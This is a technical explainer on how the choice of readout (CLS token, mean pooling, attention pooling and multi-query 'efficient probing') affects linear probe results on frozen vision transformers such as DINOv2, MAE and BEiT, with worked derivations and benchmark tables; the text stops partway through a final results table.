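# Probing frozen vision transformers: how the choice of pooling shapes what a probe reveals

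## Frozen vision transformers, their tokens and the probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the outputs of a neural network whose own weights stay fixed. Its accuracy is evidence of what those outputs contain. If a probe can identify the species of a bird in a photograph from the outputs alone, they presumably contain the information needed to tell bird species apart. A vision transformer outputs many vectors for each image. These include a patch token for each small square of the image and usually a CLS token, which belongs to no square and often serves as a summary of the whole image. The classifier needs a single vector, so whoever runs the probe must first choose a rule, called the readout, for turning the many vectors into one.

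The choice of pooling can change a probe's result a great deal. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) froze DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta AI, and trained probes on photographs of 200 bird species. A probe on the CLS token identified the correct species in 89.5% of the test images, while a probe on the plain average of the patch tokens did so in 68.6%. Both probes used the same encoder, photographs and training schedule, and both classifiers received 768 numbers per image. Pooling also changed how DINOv2 ranked against an ordinary supervised vision transformer. DINOv2 scored well below the supervised model's 85.1% with averaged patch tokens, but led it by four points with CLS tokens.

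### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies an architecture built for text to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and handles each patch as a language model handles a word. An image of H by W pixels, in patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches. At 224 by 224 pixels and P = 16, that is a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in ViT-Base, the version with 86 million parameters. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so the same image gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patch tokens.

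Before the first layer, the model puts the CLS token, which at this stage is a learned vector identical for every image, at the front of the sequence. It also adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, a transformer treats the patches as an unordered set. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left them out, accuracy on an ImageNet test with five labelled examples per class fell from 64.2% to 61.4%.

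The tokens then pass through twelve layers, each of which mixes them by self-attention. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors by learned linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. It does this separately in twelve parallel "heads", where each of the vectors has 64 numbers. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / 8),

where the 8 is the square root of 64 and the sum runs over all 197 tokens, CLS included. Each head outputs Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ for token i, a weighted average of the values of every token in the image. The layer joins the twelve outputs, maps them back to 768 numbers and adds the result to the old token. A small network then processes each token by itself, and its output is added on top in the same way.

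Any patch can therefore receive information from any other patch within a single layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head attends. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. Attention distance grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely across the image.

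By the last layer, a patch token describes more than its own 16-pixel square. It began as that square plus a position embedding, and twelve rounds of mixing have since added information from other patches. A probe that relies heavily on one patch token may therefore be using evidence from a different part of the picture. An average over the final patch tokens ignores their order (it is permutation invariant), but some information about location may survive because position was added to the vectors at the start.

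### What a probe is

Let r be the vector that the readout delivers. The simplest probe is linear and computes

ŷ = softmax(Wr + b),

which is a list of probabilities, one for each class. For 200 bird species and 768 features, W and b together hold 153,800 numbers, against 86 million in a ViT-Base encoder. Training adjusts W and b so that the correct class gets a high probability on labelled images, and it leaves the encoder alone. When r is fixed in advance, as with the CLS token or the plain average, this training problem is convex, so there are no poor local minima for the optimiser to get stuck in. A readout with trainable parts of its own generally gives up that guarantee.

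The method and its name come from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached linear classifiers to successive layers of convolutional networks, then the dominant image models, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points in the same object. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the raw input to 31% after the last block.

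The deeper probes did better even though a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image's class than a shallower one. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, because each layer computes its output from the layer below. Alain and Bengio concluded that a network's job is to put information into a convenient form. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump of the file. The dump holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can't quickly recognize the lion from it. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information is there.

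Pooling was already part of probing in 2016. Some layers of a convolutional network have millions of features, too many for a manageable probe, so Alain and Bengio pooled each of ResNet-50's feature channels over the height and width of the image before fitting the classifier.

Researchers freeze the encoder mainly because, if training could alter it, a good score might reflect what the encoder learned during the test rather than beforehand. Freezing also saves compute. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) attributes the spread of probing to the amount of compute needed to retrain large models for every evaluation. Freezing also makes readouts directly comparable. Wang and Zhang run the encoder once per batch and give the same features to every probe, each with its own optimiser, so no probe's training affects another's.

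Probing sits between two other common tests. A nearest-neighbour test (k-NN) trains nothing at all. It compares an image's vector with those of labelled images and takes the label of the closest ones, so it succeeds only if distances between the raw vectors already follow the classes. Fine-tuning goes the other way and continues to train the whole encoder on the new task, which measures how good a starting point the encoder is. The three tests can give very different pictures of the same pair of models, here on ImageNet:

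| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Huge | 49.4% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 83.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

The first two columns and DINOv2's fine-tuned score come from *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). MAE's fine-tuned score comes from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The models differ in size, training data and fine-tuning recipe, so small gaps mean little. But DINOv2's lead shrinks from 34 points under k-NN to 10 with a linear probe and less than 2 after fine-tuning, and differences in recipe are unlikely to explain all of that drop.

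He and colleagues found something similar within their own method. When they deepened the auxiliary decoder used in pretraining from one block to eight, linear probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy moved from 84.8% to 84.9%. They describe the two measures as "largely uncorrelated". Unfreezing just the last of the encoder's 24 blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, which suggests that a little more computation could recover much of what the linear probe missed.

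### How the encoders learned

Vision transformers with nearly identical architectures behave differently under a probe because their pretraining differs. The choice of readout depends most on whether the training loss acted on a summary vector, the patch tokens, or both.

**Supervised training** uses labelled images. In the original ViT, a classification head predicts the label from the CLS token, and the loss compares that prediction with the true label. This trains the CLS token directly to summarise the image, while the final patch tokens have no target of their own.

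**Self-distillation**, the method behind DINOv2, needs no labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Oquab and colleagues train both the summary (CLS) token and the patch tokens. One loss compares the student's and teacher's CLS tokens, and the other compares their tokens at patches hidden from the student. Without the patch loss, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%, but a score for labelling images region by region fell from 47.1 to 44.2. The smaller DINOv2 models, including the Base model in the bird experiment, were trained to match the largest one, again with a loss on both kinds of token.

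**Masked-image modelling** hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. MAE, the method of He and colleagues, hides 75% of the patches, runs the encoder on the rest, and uses a small decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches, and the decoder is discarded after training. No term of this loss requires the CLS token to summarise anything, so whatever information it holds is a by-product. BEiT predicts discrete codes instead of pixels. According to *Teaching Matters* (2022), a separate tokenizer first converts the patches into codes, and BEiT learns to predict the codes of the hidden patches, which make up roughly 40% of the total.

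**Image-text training** uses captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to match each image with its own caption among many. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which scores each pair separately, so the loss doesn't have to normalise over all the pairs in a batch. Both methods need one vector for the whole image to compare with the caption, and training shapes that vector directly.

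Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond the Final Layer*. Supervised ViTs, DINOv2 and CLIP use the CLS token in their objectives, which may compress information into it, while MAE avoids such compression. A standard linear probe on the CLS token therefore favours some encoders over others. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* raises this problem for MAE and similar models in particular, and adds that even in image-text models much of the signal stays spread over the patches.

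Wang and Zhang compare four encoders (MAE, BEiT, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT), and differences between them should be interpreted with some caution. They list BEiT as self-supervised, but its developers released versions from before and after fine-tuning on labels, and the file name of the version they used ends in "ft22k", which apparently marks the fine-tuned one. If so, its results are weak evidence about masked-image modelling alone. The training images also differ between encoders: MAE learned only from ImageNet, while Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 on 142 million images, which they assembled by searching the web for pictures similar to those in ImageNet and several fine-grained datasets. A gap between two of these encoders may therefore come from the objective or from the images. Comparing two readouts on one encoder holds both fixed, so it is a cleaner way to study pooling.

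### ImageNet, CUB and Cars

Three datasets recur in this literature. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 varied classes of objects and animals. It is the standard benchmark, but many encoders were pretrained on its images, some with its labels. CUB covers 200 bird species and Cars covers 196 car models, so random guessing would score about 0.5% on either.

CUB and Cars are harder tests for a readout because they are fine-grained. The classes in each dataset share one general shape, and two classes may differ only in a spot of colour on the wing or the form of a headlight. Using the official outlines of the birds in the CUB test images, Wang and Zhang found that a randomly chosen patch lands on the bird 21.6% of the time on DINOv2's grid and 12.6% of the time on the grids of the other three encoders. A plain average of patch tokens gives every patch the same weight,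 whether it shows the bird or the background.

### Two inferences

People who cite a probe's accuracy as a fact about an encoder usually infer either that low accuracy means the information is missing or that high accuracy means the encoder has encoded it.

In the bird experiment, a probe on the average of DINOv2's tokens reaches only 68.6%, but the encoder does separate the species, since its CLS token gives 89.5%. The patch tokens also carry this information, because a readout that learns an order for them reaches 82.3%. The 68.6% therefore supports only a claim about the average of the tokens under one particular training recipe.

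The 82.3%, however, may overstate what the encoder learned in pretraining. That readout has trainable parts, and the more a probe can learn, the more of its accuracy may come from its own training. Even a simple probe can do well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a network for handwritten digits before training the network, and the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% on features from its random layers. A high score is therefore evidence of what pretraining put into an encoder only if the same probe does clearly worse without that pretraining, which is why later work adds control tasks and untrained baselines.

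## Reading a single vector: the CLS token and mean pooling

The two most common readouts have no trainable parts. Let h_cls be the final CLS token and h₁, …, h_N the final patch tokens of an image. Then

r_CLS = h_cls  and  r_mean = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ.

Neither taking the CLS token nor mean pooling has parameters, so training can change only the classifier. With 768 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each probe has 769,000 trainable parameters, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in size.

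### The mean as an average of patch scores

Putting the average into a linear classifier gives

W r_mean + b = (1/N) Σᵢ (W hᵢ + b).

The right-hand side applies the classifier to each patch token separately and then averages the resulting class scores. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) use this form in *BEiT*, where they multiply each patch token by the weight matrix, average over the patches and take a softmax. The two sides always agree on the scores that enter the softmax, but not on the probabilities that come out. The identity also fails for a classifier with a hidden layer, because a nonlinear function of an average generally differs from the average of the function.

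A mean-pooled linear probe is easy to audit. If w_c is the row of W for class c, patch i contributes w_c·hᵢ/N to that class's score, and these contributions plus the bias add up exactly to the score. Anyone with the trained weights can draw the contributions as a map over the image. The map shows which tokens the score came from, but not which pixels, because self-attention has already mixed information between patches.

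Mean pooling gives every patch in every image the same weight, 1/N. Suppose a bird covers 25 of 196 patches, which is about the average that Wang and Zhang measured on CUB. On each bird patch, the probe scores the correct species 4 points above a similar one, and on each of the 171 background patches it scores the similar species 0.6 points higher. The average difference is (25 × 4 − 171 × 0.6)/196 = −0.013, so the probe picks the wrong species even though the correct one scores higher on every bird patch. Training can reduce this problem by finding probe weights that give background tokens about the same score for every species, but it can't lower the background's weight in the average.

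An average also can't distinguish strong evidence in one place from weak evidence everywhere. If one patch scores 98 and the other 195 score zero, the average is 0.5, the same as if all 196 patches scored 0.5.

The CLS token doesn't have this restriction, because its attention weights change from image to image and can favour a few patches. But the encoder learned how to set these weights in pretraining and is now frozen, so a probe on the CLS token can't adjust them for birds or cars. The probe is also harder to audit, because the information in the CLS token has passed through many nonlinear layers and no exact formula divides the class score among the patches.

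### Shuffled tokens and information about position

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so mean pooling is permutation invariant. Wang and Zhang checked this on a trained MAE probe with 2,048 ImageNet images. Shuffling the patch tokens, reversing them or sorting them by similarity to the CLS token didn't change the mean-pooled probe's accuracy. A CLS probe is also unaffected, because it doesn't use the final patch tokens.

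This applies only to the encoder's output tokens. Shuffling the photograph's patches before they enter the encoder changes their position embeddings, so self-attention produces different tokens and the average changes.

Some information about position can therefore survive averaging, though not all of it. Suppose each final token were the sum of a content vector and a position vector, hᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ. The average token would then be the average content vector plus the average position vector. Every image contains every position exactly once, so the average position vector would be the same for all images and would carry no information about any of them.

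Information that combines content with position can survive averaging. Suppose one of the 768 features is active only in tokens that show something red in the upper half of the image. Its average is then proportional to the number of such patches, and a linear classifier can use it to separate a red spot near the top from one near the bottom. A transformer's nonlinear layers can compute such features, but whether a given encoder does so in a form that the average preserves has to be tested, because permutation invariance alone doesn't determine it.

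### Dilution

Averaging also shrinks the effect of small details. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, by Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), derives by how much. Take two versions of an image that differ only in one small object, and let Δhᵢ be the resulting change in patch token i. The average changes by

Δr_mean = (1/N) Σᵢ Δhᵢ.

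If the edit changes M of the N tokens and barely affects the rest, the average shifts by approximately (M/N) Δh̄, where Δh̄ is the average shift of the M affected tokens. For an object that covers 4 of 196 patches, the average shifts by 4/196, or 2.0%, of Δh̄. In squared distance, which many similarity measures use, the fraction is (4/196)², or 0.042%.

The approximation assumes that the edit leaves the other tokens nearly unchanged. If self-attention has spread information about the object across the image, more tokens change and the average shifts by more than the M/N estimate.

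A small shift in the average is hard to read when the other 192 tokens also vary from image to image. If they stayed constant, a classifier could recover the full difference by multiplying the relevant weights by 49. Suppose the edit shifts each of the 4 tokens by δ along some direction, and each of the others varies along the same direction with standard deviation σ. If the others vary independently, their fluctuations partly cancel, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the average is 4/√192, or 0.29, times δ/σ. If they all vary together, as they might when the lighting or the whole background changes, the ratio falls to 4/192, or 0.02, times δ/σ. Neighbouring patches usually resemble each other, so real images probably lie between these two cases.

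On CUB, the bird covers about 12.6% of a 196-patch grid, so mean pooling shrinks a change that affects every patch on the bird to about an eighth of its size. The signal from a wing bar or eye ring that covers one or two patches shrinks to 1% or less, unless self-attention has already copied it to other tokens.

### Results for four encoders

Wang and Zhang trained both probes on CUB and Cars for each of their four encoders. The accuracies below are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points.

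| Encoder | CUB, CLS | CUB, mean | Cars, CLS | Cars, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 89.5% | 68.6% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| BEiT | 80.8% | 88.3% | 57.3% | 76.4% |
| Supervised ViT | 85.5% | 85.1% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| MAE | 28.9% | 19.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

No single readout is best in every case. On CUB, DINOv2 beats BEiT by nearly 9 points with CLS tokens, but BEiT leads by nearly 20 points with mean pooling.

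Most of this pattern follows from which vector the encoder's earlier training used. Suppose an encoder learns from labels, where p is its predicted probabilities and y is the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). If the classifier uses the CLS token, the gradient of the loss is Wᵀ(p − y) for that token and zero for every final patch token. If the classifier uses the average of the patch tokens, each final patch token receives the gradient Wᵀ(p − y)/N. This gradient is the same whatever the patch shows, so training pushes all the patch tokens toward the image's class.

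### Patch tokens in supervised transformers

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by training two versions of the vision transformer. The standard version classifies from the CLS token, while the other has no CLS token and averages the final patch tokens. They then trained a separate linear probe on each patch token, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class, and averaged the accuracies over positions.

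In the upper layers, probes on single tokens from the mean-pooled model did well, while probes on single patch tokens from the CLS-trained model did poorly. A probe on one token from the mean-pooled model's last layer was about as accurate as a probe on all the tokens pooled together, which suggests that each token had come to describe the whole image. Raghu and colleagues also compared final tokens with patches of the input image, using a measure of whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in similar ways. In the CLS-trained model, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the patch at their own location. This correspondence was much weaker in the mean-pooled model.

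Wang and Zhang's supervised ViT has a CLS token but loses almost no accuracy when a probe averages its patches, contrary to what the results above would suggest. An experiment by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, helps to explain why. They took a supervised ViT-B/16 that classified 84.2% of ImageNet validation images correctly from its CLS token, and applied its classification head to individual patch tokens. Accuracy averaged 75.8% across patch positions and was 80.2% at the best position. The head had never been trained on patch tokens, so these must closely resemble the CLS token by the end of the network.

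Ghiasi and colleagues also kept the CLS token apart from the patches until just before the twelfth layer, then inserted it with the same value for every image. The model still classified 78.6% of the images correctly, so a single layer was enough to gather most of the evidence into the CLS token. That layer applies the same weights to every token, so it probably gathers similar evidence into the patch tokens too, even though they receive no direct gradient from the loss. If every token holds roughly the same summary, averaging them loses little information.

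Ghiasi and colleagues present this as contradicting Raghu and colleagues, but differences between the experiments may account for much of the disagreement. Most of the models in the earlier study were trained on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset, and the probes learned ImageNet's classes from ten examples per class. The later study used a head already trained on those classes. A token can contain enough of a summary for a well-trained head to use while still resembling its own patch in other respects. The later experiment is the closer match for a probe on the final layer of a supervised ViT, since Wang and Zhang also used a ViT-B/16.

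### The BEiT checkpoint

BEiT's strong result with mean pooling looks surprising for an encoder listed as self-supervised in Wang and Zhang's results table, because masked-image pretraining does not optimize for a good average or a good CLS token.

But the checkpoint they used, beit-base-patch16-224-pt22k-ft22k, was self-supervised only during pretraining. It was then fine-tuned with labels, as its file name suggests. Its model card, Hugging Face's *BEiT (base-sized model, fine-tuned on ImageNet-22k)*, describes both stages as using the same dataset of 14 million images in 21,841 classes. One paragraph of the card instead gives the smaller, 1,000-class ImageNet as the fine-tuning data, but the card's title and its example code, which outputs one of 21,841 classes, agree with the larger dataset. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop BEiT, also lists fine-tuning on ImageNet-22k in its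 catalogue entry for this checkpoint.

According to the card, BEiT models also classify by averaging the final patch tokens, which matches Bao and colleagues' fine-tuning formula. BEiT had therefore learned to classify thousands of categories from this average before anyone probed it. The final CLS token had no direct loss in either stage. It still reaches 80.8% on CUB, presumably because it passes through the same layers as the patch tokens and takes in some of the same information.

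Results without labels are much weaker. Bao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the averaged patch tokens of BEiT's Base model before any fine-tuning, and it reached 56.7% on ImageNet at the best layer. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached 78.2% at the same size. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, in which methods like DINO learn to gather features into a global vector and BEiT does not. After full fine-tuning, the two encoders were nearly equal, at 83.2% for BEiT and 82.8% for DINO.

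Wang and Zhang's MAE probe on averaged tokens reaches 58.1% on ImageNet, close to the label-free BEiT's score. The comparison is rough because the protocols differ in training length and layer, but it suggests that the 69-point gap between BEiT and MAE on CUB averages comes mostly from BEiT's fine-tuning on labels, rather than from the choice to predict codes or pixels. A direct test would repeat the experiment with Hugging Face's *BEiT (base-sized model, pre-trained only)*. *Teaching Matters* used versions without fine-tuning to isolate the effect of the pretraining method.

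### DINOv2 and MAE

DINOv2's patch loss compares tokens patch by patch, so each patch token can continue to describe its own location. In CUB images, the bird covers only about a fifth of DINOv2's patch grid, so the average of such tokens mostly describes the background. The CLS token is trained with its own loss and doesn't have this problem.

Other causes may contribute to the 21-point gap. Some vision transformers produce a few patch tokens with abnormally large norms, which can distort an average. All the probes shared one training schedule, and the averaged features may also have needed a different learning rate or more training.

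MAE does badly with both readouts because its loss didn't train either vector to summarize the image. The weakness is much worse on fine-grained classes than on ImageNet, where the same encoder reaches 56.7% with the CLS token and 58.1% with the average. Readouts that treat patches unequally score far higher on the same MAE tokens, so the low numbers in the table don't show that MAE's output lacks information about birds or cars.

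For MAE, BEiT and DINOv2, the average does better relative to the CLS token on Cars than on CUB. Dilution would produce this pattern if cars fill more of their photographs than birds do. That seems likely, but Wang and Zhang measured object outlines only for CUB.

### What distances between CLS tokens miss

Even when the CLS token is the right vector, the result depends on how a test uses it. *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing*, an undated web report from the University of Toronto, used style transfer to redraw 1,000 photographs of objects in the style of each of 1,000 paintings. This produced a million images, each labeled by object and by style.

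One study tested CLS tokens from five frozen encoders: a supervised ViT, CLIP, BEiT3, DINOv3 and MAE. It checked whether each image had the same style as its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. With unmodified late-layer CLS tokens, the styles matched less than 1% of the time for every encoder. After a trained linear map reduced the tokens from 768 to 256 dimensions, the match rate rose to about 88%, although the encoder for that figure isn't given.

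The linear map changes how much each direction in the CLS token contributes to the comparison. It can't add information about style, since its output depends only on that token. Cosine similarity on the original token uses all the directions as they are, so those that vary most dominate. Suppose two pictures of different objects typically lie 10 units apart, while pictures of the same object in two styles lie 1 unit apart. The nearest neighbour of a picture will then nearly always be the same object in a different style. A map that shrinks the object directions a hundredfold leaves different objects 0.1 units apart, so the nearest neighbour then shares the picture's style.

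A second page on the same work, the University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, describes how the researchers trained the map. It has 196,608 weights and no bias, and its loss pulls images of the same style together and pushes images of different styles apart. The researchers held out a fifth of the styles to test the map on paintings it had not seen in training. As they made the style probe larger or moved it to deeper layers, the images it still matched wrongly more often showed the same kind of object as the query, so the map had not removed all the information about objects. With a probe for objects, the wrong matches more often shared the query's style instead. In one case, the nearest neighbour of a picture of broccoli was a lobster in the same style.

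In this benchmark, a style is whatever the transfer method copies from one painting. The method imposes the average and spread of certain image features, so some of the 88% may reflect colour and texture rather than style in an art historian's sense. The comparison with raw cosine similarity shows that a failed nearest-neighbour test on CLS tokens is poor evidence that the information is missing from them, but it doesn't show how much of the result depends on pretraining.

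### Choosing a default

A reasonable default is the vector used to compute the image-level loss in the encoder's last training stage. This is the CLS token for DINOv2 and for a supervised ViT with a CLS classifier, and the average for the fine-tuned BEiT. A transformer like the mean-pooled one of Raghu and colleagues has no CLS token to choose. This rule predicts which readout should do better but not the margin, which is small for the supervised ViT and large for BEiT.

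The training code or the original paper is a safer guide to pooling than general advice, because it shows which vector the loss used. The model card for the fine-tuned BEiT says that people typically put a linear layer on the CLS token, and it mentions averaging as an alternative. With this checkpoint, using the CLS token lowers the score by 7 points on CUB and 19 on Cars.

Mean pooling is also a good choice for studying the patch tokens themselves, or a property that appears across the whole image, such as lighting or texture. In those cases nearly every patch carries some of the signal, so averaging removes noise rather than signal. For an encoder such as MAE, which never learned an image-level summary, neither the CLS token nor mean pooling is a safe default. Both also work poorly when the answer depends on a small object among many others, as Michalkiewicz and colleagues found when the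 label was a particular combination of colour and shape.

Some protocols avoid the choice by joining the two vectors end to end. In a ViT-Base this gives the classifier 1,536 numbers, and its scores become

W₁h_cls + W₂r_mean + b.

Setting W₂ to zero gives the CLS probe, and setting W₁ to zero gives the mean-pooled probe. With enough training, the joined probe can therefore fit its training images at least as well as either one. This is useful for comparing many encoders, because a single fixed readout would favour models whose pretraining suits it. The joined probe may still do worse on test images, because it has twice as many weights as either single probe and can overfit more easily, especially on datasets like CUB with few images per class. If one vector has much larger values than the other, it can also dominate early training unless the researcher first rescales them to match.

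The score of a probe on the joined vectors doesn't show which vector supplied the information. The sizes of W₁ and W₂ are a poor guide, since the two vectors overlap in content and the classifier can split its weights between them in many ways. Training a separate probe on each vector allows a direct comparison and takes little extra compute when the encoder is frozen. Joining also can't make either vector more selective, because the CLS vector still depends on attention weights from pretraining and the mean-pooled vector still gives every patch a weight of 1/N.

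## Weighting patches by content: attention pooling

Mean pooling weights every patch equally, and pretraining has already fixed how the CLS token weights the patches. With attention pooling, the probe learns from the new task's labels how to weight them. The result is a weighted average of patch tokens whose weights change with the image, so the patches showing a bird can get most of the weight wherever the bird is in the photograph.

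### A single learned query

The simplest version adds one trainable vector to a linear probe. This vector, the query u, is as long as a patch token. The probe scores each token by its dot product with the query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the tokens with those weights:

sᵢ = u·hᵢ,  aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ),  r = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ.

The linear classifier then computes softmax(Wr + b) as before. The encoder's own attention layers work similarly, except that each token supplies its own query, while the probe uses one query for all images.

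The softmax turns differences in score into ratios of weight. A token that scores 2 points above another gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight. In the earlier example, 25 bird patches favoured the correct species by 4 points each and 171 background patches opposed it by 0.6 each, so the plain average favoured the wrong species. If the query scores bird patches 2 points above background patches, the bird patches' share of the total weight rises from 13% to 52%. The weighted average is then 0.52 × 4 − 0.48 × 0.6, or about 1.8 points in favour of the correct species.

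The labels name the species but don't mark where the bird is, so the query has to learn this indirectly. Let g = Wᵀ(p − y) be the gradient of the loss with respect to r. The gradient with respect to the score of patch i is then

aᵢ g·(hᵢ − r).

Training raises a patch's score when moving the pooled vector r toward that patch's token would reduce the loss. Over many images, this changes the query so that it gives higher scores to the kinds of token that support correct answers. A patch whose weight is close to zero receives almost no gradient, so poor early weights can persist. This is one way attention pooling makes the training problem non-convex.

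Wang and Zhang tested attention pooling on MAE with ImageNet. It reached 67.7%, against 58.1% for mean pooling, although the query adds only 768 parameters to the classifier's 769,000. Their second probe, content-weighted pooling, also takes a softmax over one linear score per token and also reached 67.7%. Averaging only the 16 highest-scoring tokens gave 50.2%, less than mean pooling. If those 16 tokens count equally, a small change in a score usually doesn't change the result, so the scorer gets no gradient from the loss.

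Attention pooling is still permutation invariant. Each score depends only on the token itself, so shuffling the tokens reorders the weights in the same way and leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The weights can still depend on position in the image. If each token is again the sum of a content vector and a position vector, its score is u·cᵢ + u·pᵢ. The second term depends only on the patch's place in the grid, so a learned query can, for example, give more weight to patches near the centre of the photograph.

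### Several queries

A single query gives each patch one weight, which the probe uses for every class. If one pair of species differs in the beak and another in the wing, the probe has to use the same weights for both comparisons, and it mixes evidence from beak and wing in one average. In a crowded scene, a single query may also give more weight to the wrong object.

With M queries, the probe computes M sets of weights and M averages. If the probe passed on all the averages at full length, 32 queries would give the classifier 24,576 numbers per image, and it would need 24.6 million weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most multi-query probes therefore add a value projection W_V, a learned 768 by 768 matrix cut into M horizontal slices. Slice j shortens the average from query j to 768/M numbers, and the probe joins the shortened vectors into one of length 768. Each query contributes 64 numbers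 when there are 12 queries, and 24 when there are 32.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, which Bill Psomas and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, tests how much this projection, W_V, matters. On MAE's Base model, a 12-query probe scored 75.1% on ImageNet with the projection and 72.1% without it. Without W_V, each query can pass on only a fixed block of 64 of the encoder's original features.

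Psomas and colleagues also added a value projection to mean pooling, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. With the projection, the classifier computes WW_V r, but WW_V is a matrix of the same size as W, so an ordinary linear probe could have learned it directly. The projection therefore adds no capacity, and the 1.3-point gain must come from how training proceeds. Similarly small gaps between other probes may also reflect optimisation rather than better pooling.

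### What the main variants learn

Researchers have proposed many forms of attention pooling, some for probing and others for tasks such as image retrieval. Psomas and colleagues describe them in one framework. The variants differ in where the query comes from, whether a learned "key" projection transforms the tokens before scoring, whether a value projection transforms them before averaging, and what happens to the average afterwards. The parameter counts below are for tokens of width 768 and cover only the parts that determine the weights, excluding biases and normalisation layers.

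| Variant | Source of the query | Other learned parts | Parameters that set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbMILP | One learned vector | None | 768 |
| AIM | One short learned vector per head | Key and value projections | 590,592 |
| SimPool | A learned projection of the image's average token | Key projection | 1,179,648 |
| V-JEPA | A learned vector and a learned projection of it, divided among heads | Key, value and output projections, then a two-layer network | 1,180,416 |
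| Efficient probing | 32 learned vectors of full width | Value projection | 24,576 |

AbMILP is the single-query probe described above. AIM and V-JEPA are pretrained encoders, but here the names refer to the probes their developers used to evaluate them. SimPool is unusual because its query changes with the image. It projects the average token to form the query, then compares that query with each projected patch token. V-JEPA's probe is effectively a full transformer block, so a good score may come partly from the small network after the pooling step.

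Psomas and colleagues also tried replacing the dot product that scores patches in the single-query probe with a small network. This raised accuracy on MAE from 71.7% to 72.3% with two layers and 72.8% with three. Each extra layer added 590,592 parameters. A 12-query probe with a value projection has about as many parameters as the two-layer version but scores 75.1%, so the parameters raise accuracy more when used for extra queries and a value projection than for a deeper scorer.

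### Folding the key projection into the query

Efficient probing is Psomas and colleagues' own variant, and it follows from a short piece of algebra. In the standard form that AIM uses, with 12 heads, head j has a query qⱼ of 64 numbers and its own slice Kⱼ of the key projection, a 64 by 768 matrix. It scores token i as

qⱼ·(Kⱼhᵢ) = (Kⱼᵀqⱼ)·hᵢ = uⱼ·hᵢ.

The scores depend on Kⱼ and qⱼ only through the vector uⱼ = Kⱼᵀqⱼ, which has 768 entries and is the same for every image. Efficient probing learns uⱼ directly and drops the key projection. The two forms can produce exactly the same sets of weights, because any vector of 768 numbers can be written as Kⱼᵀqⱼ for some Kⱼ and qⱼ.

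The standard form needs 768 × 768 parameters for the key projection and 768 for the queries, or 590,592 in total. Efficient probing with 32 queries needs 32 × 768 = 24,576, about 24 times fewer. Both forms also have a value projection and a classifier, which together take about 1.36 million parameters on ImageNet, so the whole probe only shrinks from roughly 1.95 million parameters in the standard form to 1.38 million in efficient probing.

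Two forms with equal capacity can still give different results, because gradient descent can behave differently when it adjusts two factors instead of their product. In the comparison on MAE, though, both forms had 12 sets of weights and reached 75.1%.

Simply deleting the key projection from the standard form doesn't work as well. Each head's query still has only 64 numbers, so the head can compare it with only 64 of a token's 768 features. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9% with 12 heads, but only from 71.8% to 71.7% with one head, whose query already spans all 768 features.

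### Gains by type of pretraining

Psomas and colleagues compared efficient probing with linear probing on 19 frozen encoders, training each probe on ImageNet for 90 epochs. All the efficient probes in the results selected here have 32 queries.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Linear probe | Efficient probing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Base | Masked images | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
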